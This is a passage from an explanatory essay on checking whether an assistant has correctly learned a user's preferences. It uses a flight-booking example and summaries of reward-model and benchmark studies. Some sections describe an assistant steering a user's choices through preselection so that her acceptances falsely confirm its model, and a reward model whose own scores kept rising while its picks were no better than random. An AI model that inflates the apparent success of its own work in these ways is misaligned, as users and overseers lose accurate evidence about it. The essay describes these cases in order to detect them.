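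The last row is harder to interpret. The general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, had no information about the users, so its 75.5% doesn't show that it had learned their individual tastes. The users never chose between the answers, and human raters gave the answers labelled as preferred higher marks for general helpfulness (4.97 out of 5, against 4.30 for the others), which may explain part of the score. The personalised methods were at a disadvantage because the data contained only one question per user. General models became less accurate when they were given a user's raw history. When a separate program first turned that history into a list of likely requirements, they regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history.

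*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people judge pairs of answers to questions they themselves had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person and the other didn't. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time, so using memories about a user didn't reliably produce an answer they liked better.

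A reward model trained on these judgments predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. When ten participants repeated some judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 74% of the cases where their first preference had been strong. This implies a ceiling on accuracy of between 74% and 85%, so the reward model may be close to the limit, although the estimate rests on only 46 repeated judgments. The researchers always tested the model on people whose judgments it hadn't seen, so it had learned what people in general like about the use of memories rather than one person's taste.

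### Predicting one kind of evidence from another

Held-out comparisons have the same faults as the comparisons used to train the model. If the traveller misread "layover" as total travel time, she misread it in both sets. A stricter test is to fit the reward function to her comparisons and then use it to predict her bookings.

Suppose her comparisons imply a value of $50 an hour. At β = 1, she should take flight B in about 24% of her bookings from the four flights. If she takes it in seven out of ten, something is wrong, because the chance of her choosing B at least that often is about 0.3%. A different β for bookings wouldn't explain this, since A should be her most frequent choice at any positive β. The assistant should check for a wrong choice set, an unusual role or a missing feature before it changes the $50 estimate.

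The reverse test is weaker when her bookings vary little. If she always books A, her choices fit any value from $40 to $300 an hour, so they don't predict whether she would pick B or C in a comparison. The assistant should count only the predictions that her bookings support. If each source predicts the other, that is good evidence, unless the same bias affects both.

Rezk and colleagues ran a related test on researchers' writing. They trained reward models to rank the title an author had given a paper above the title of a similar paper. They then used these models to steer a language model as it wrote titles, and measured how many words its titles shared with the real ones. With a mid-sized language model, the overlap was 45.1 out of 100 for both a shared reward model that ranked 85% of pairs correctly and a personalised one that ranked 66% correctly. Without any reward model, it was 44.9.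 Putting relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt instead raised it to 46.8.

A 19-point advantage in ranking made no difference to the writing, though this may be because a title depends heavily on what the paper is about, or because of the steering method rather than the learned rewards. The shared reward model's own scores would not have shown this, because it rated the titles it steered above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time. An assistant that uses a reward function to choose a flight shouldn't use the same function to judge that choice.

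### Menus on which the candidates disagree

Reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can lead to different recommendations in another, so the assistant should look for a menu on which they rank the options differently. Suppose the traveller's past layovers never exceeded five hours. One candidate function sets the cost of every layover hour at $50, while another does the same for the first five hours but sets each later hour at $150. Both make the same predictions about every trip on record.

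On a new route, she can choose a nine-hour layover for $400 or a one-hour layover for $900. Under the first candidate, the long layover is better by $100, and at β = 1 she takes it with probability 0.73. Under the second, it is worse by $300, and she takes it with probability 0.05. If the candidates are equally likely beforehand and she takes the short layover, the probability of the second rises to 0.78.

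Larian and colleagues could score their learned rewards against the true one in new environments. A real traveller's true reward isn't available, so the assistant has to compare the reward it learned with her choices from the new menu. It can do this before she moves to another city by showing her a mock menu, but her answers will then have no real consequences. Passing this check is weak evidence that the learned reward will hold in environments that differ in ways the assistant hasn't tested.

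### Separating values from surface features

A menu can also separate a value from the features that usually go with it. Suppose every flight the traveller has refused was with an airline that mistreats its staff and flies old planes. She could be objecting to either the mistreatment or the old planes. The assistant can offer her a flight on a new plane with the same airline, or on an old plane with a competitor.

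*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models attribute a user's choices to values or to surface features. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred options that paired one value with one surface feature, such as harm avoidance with formal language. The alternative always paired a different value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the option with the preferred value or the one with the preferred style.

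Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and every one scored below 50%. More examples made no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, while telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The rate varied by value, from about chance for tradition (51%) to well below the average for keeping promises and self-improvement.

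The models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The benchmark's answers also don't come from a real user. The example choices support both explanations equally, and a person might care more about the style. In the validation studies, people who knew the user's value picked the matching option in 91% of cases, but nobody measured how often people would infer the value from the examples alone.

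The low scores still show a strong tendency to generalise from the surface feature, which is a poor default when the value matters more. When the feature and the value overlap perfectly, an assistant has no good reason to guess either way. It should show the traveller the pair that separates them, or ask why she refused.

### Showing her the estimate and what follows from it

The traveller can catch errors that no menu was designed to find. The assistant can tell her that it thinks an hour is worth $50 to her, list the flights it would book for her next few trips, and let her change either. She needs to see both, because $50 may sound right until she sees that the assistant would book her a flight with a five-hour wait, and a sensible booking may come from a figure that will lead to a bad one on the next route.

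When she corrects the assistant, it should refit its model of her values as well as change the booking. If she rejects a flight because it leaves at 6 a.m., the assistant should add departure time as a feature instead of changing the value of an hour. If her answers to repeated questions conflict, it can point this out to her, as Keswani and colleagues suggest.

Her approval of the assistant's summary of her values is informative only to the extent that she would have objected to a wrong one. Suppose the assistant gives its summary a 50% chance of being right, and she approves right summaries 95% of the time. If she would also approve 80% of wrong ones, her approval raises that chance only to 54%. If she would approve just 20% of wrong ones, her approval raises it to 83%.

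People can accept a wrong account of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. Four times per person, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. The workers did not report 91% of these swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

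The texts were unfamiliar, the task was low-stakes, and the workers couldn't see the two answers side by side when justifying their choice. The traveller will probably notice if the assistant gets her favourite route wrong. But the experiment is a good reason to ask her more than "Is this right?" The assistant could show her two summaries, one at $50 and one at $20, with the bookings each would lead to, and ask which describes her without revealing which one it inferred.

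### Agreement that the system produced

Her acceptance of a booking is even weaker evidence if the assistant influenced it. Suppose that 60% of the time she accepts whatever flight the assistant preselects, and otherwise she chooses from all four flights as before, with β = 1. When the assistant preselects D, she takes it 73% of the time; the figure is 70% for B and still 61% for C. An assistant that counted acceptances as correct predictions would appear to have learned her values well whichever flight it preselected.

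To measure this influence, the assistant can sometimes show her the flights in random order with nothing preselected. It should also occasionally ask her to choose from a full list, because her accepting a recommendation isn't evidence that a flight left off the list was worse. It should reserve these unassisted choices for testing, since its recommendations shaped the others. Influence may last beyond a single decision. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people were shown a face they hadn't chosen as if they had chosen it, and carried the false preference into later choices.

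Sometimes she can't judge the outcome. She may approve a forty-minute connection because she doesn't know how often passengers miss it, just as the worker approved a false statement about Lucifer. Her approval shows only that the booking looks good to her. The assistant should tell her the odds before she decides, ask again after the trip, and check facts such as delay records without relying on her opinion.

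Faulty approvals are hard to detect once a model has learned from them. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, one model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With half reversed, the answer the model chose from 64 was no better than one picked at random, yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

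### Telling a changed mind from noise

Even an estimate that passes every test can go out of date. Suppose twenty well-placed answers in March give an estimate of $50 an hour and twenty in September give $20. At β = 1, each estimate has a standard error of about $11, so the $30 gap is 1.9 times its standard error. Noise alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

A third set of answers in October would help. If it points to $50 again, September was probably a bad month. If it points to $20, either her preference or her circumstances have probably changed. Most variation over short periods may be temporary. In the kidney-allocation study, agreement between models fitted to different sessions fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

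The way the questions were asked may also have affected the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating questions over time, rewording them, changing the order of the options and asking several questions about the same idea. If the traveller's answer changes whenever the cheaper flight is listed first, the assistant has found an effect of the order. If her answer varies over time with no pattern, she may have no settled preference to learn.

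Consistency checks can matter a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful AI requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. But consistent answers don't prove that the assistant has understood the person. If a woman choosing flights always takes "convenient" to mean "no change of terminal" and the assistant takes it to mean "short layover", its estimate of her values can be wrong even though her answers are stable.

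### What justifies discarding old evidence

A choice's age alone is a weak reason to discard it. Conflict with the current estimate of the person's values is an even weaker reason, because the estimate may be wrong. How to treat the choice depends on what has changed since the person made it.

| What the assistant learns | What to do with the old choices |
|---|---|
| She misread the menu or never saw the other flights | Correct the choice set or remove them, however recent they are |
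| Her employer used to pay and now she does | Keep them and add who paid as a feature |
| She says she now minds waiting less, and later unassisted choices agree | Stop using them to estimate the value of an hour, but keep what they show about other features |
| Her choices drift and she can't say why | Reduce their weight gradually and ask again |

A change that follows the assistant's own recommendations needs more scrutiny. If the assistant has offered her only long layovers for a year, she may have become used to them or given up looking for anything else. Before it lowers its estimate of how much she values an hour, it should show her some short layovers again and ask whether she would want to go back to them.

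Gradual forgetting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose she answers one well-placed question a week at β = 1. If the assistant halves the weight of each answer every six months, the long-run standard error is about $6 as long as her values stay the same. Halving the weight every four weeks lets the assistant detect a change much sooner but raises the standard error to about $15. At that rate, noise alone could make it switch her between flights A and D, so it should forget slowly by default and faster only when she confirms that something has changed.
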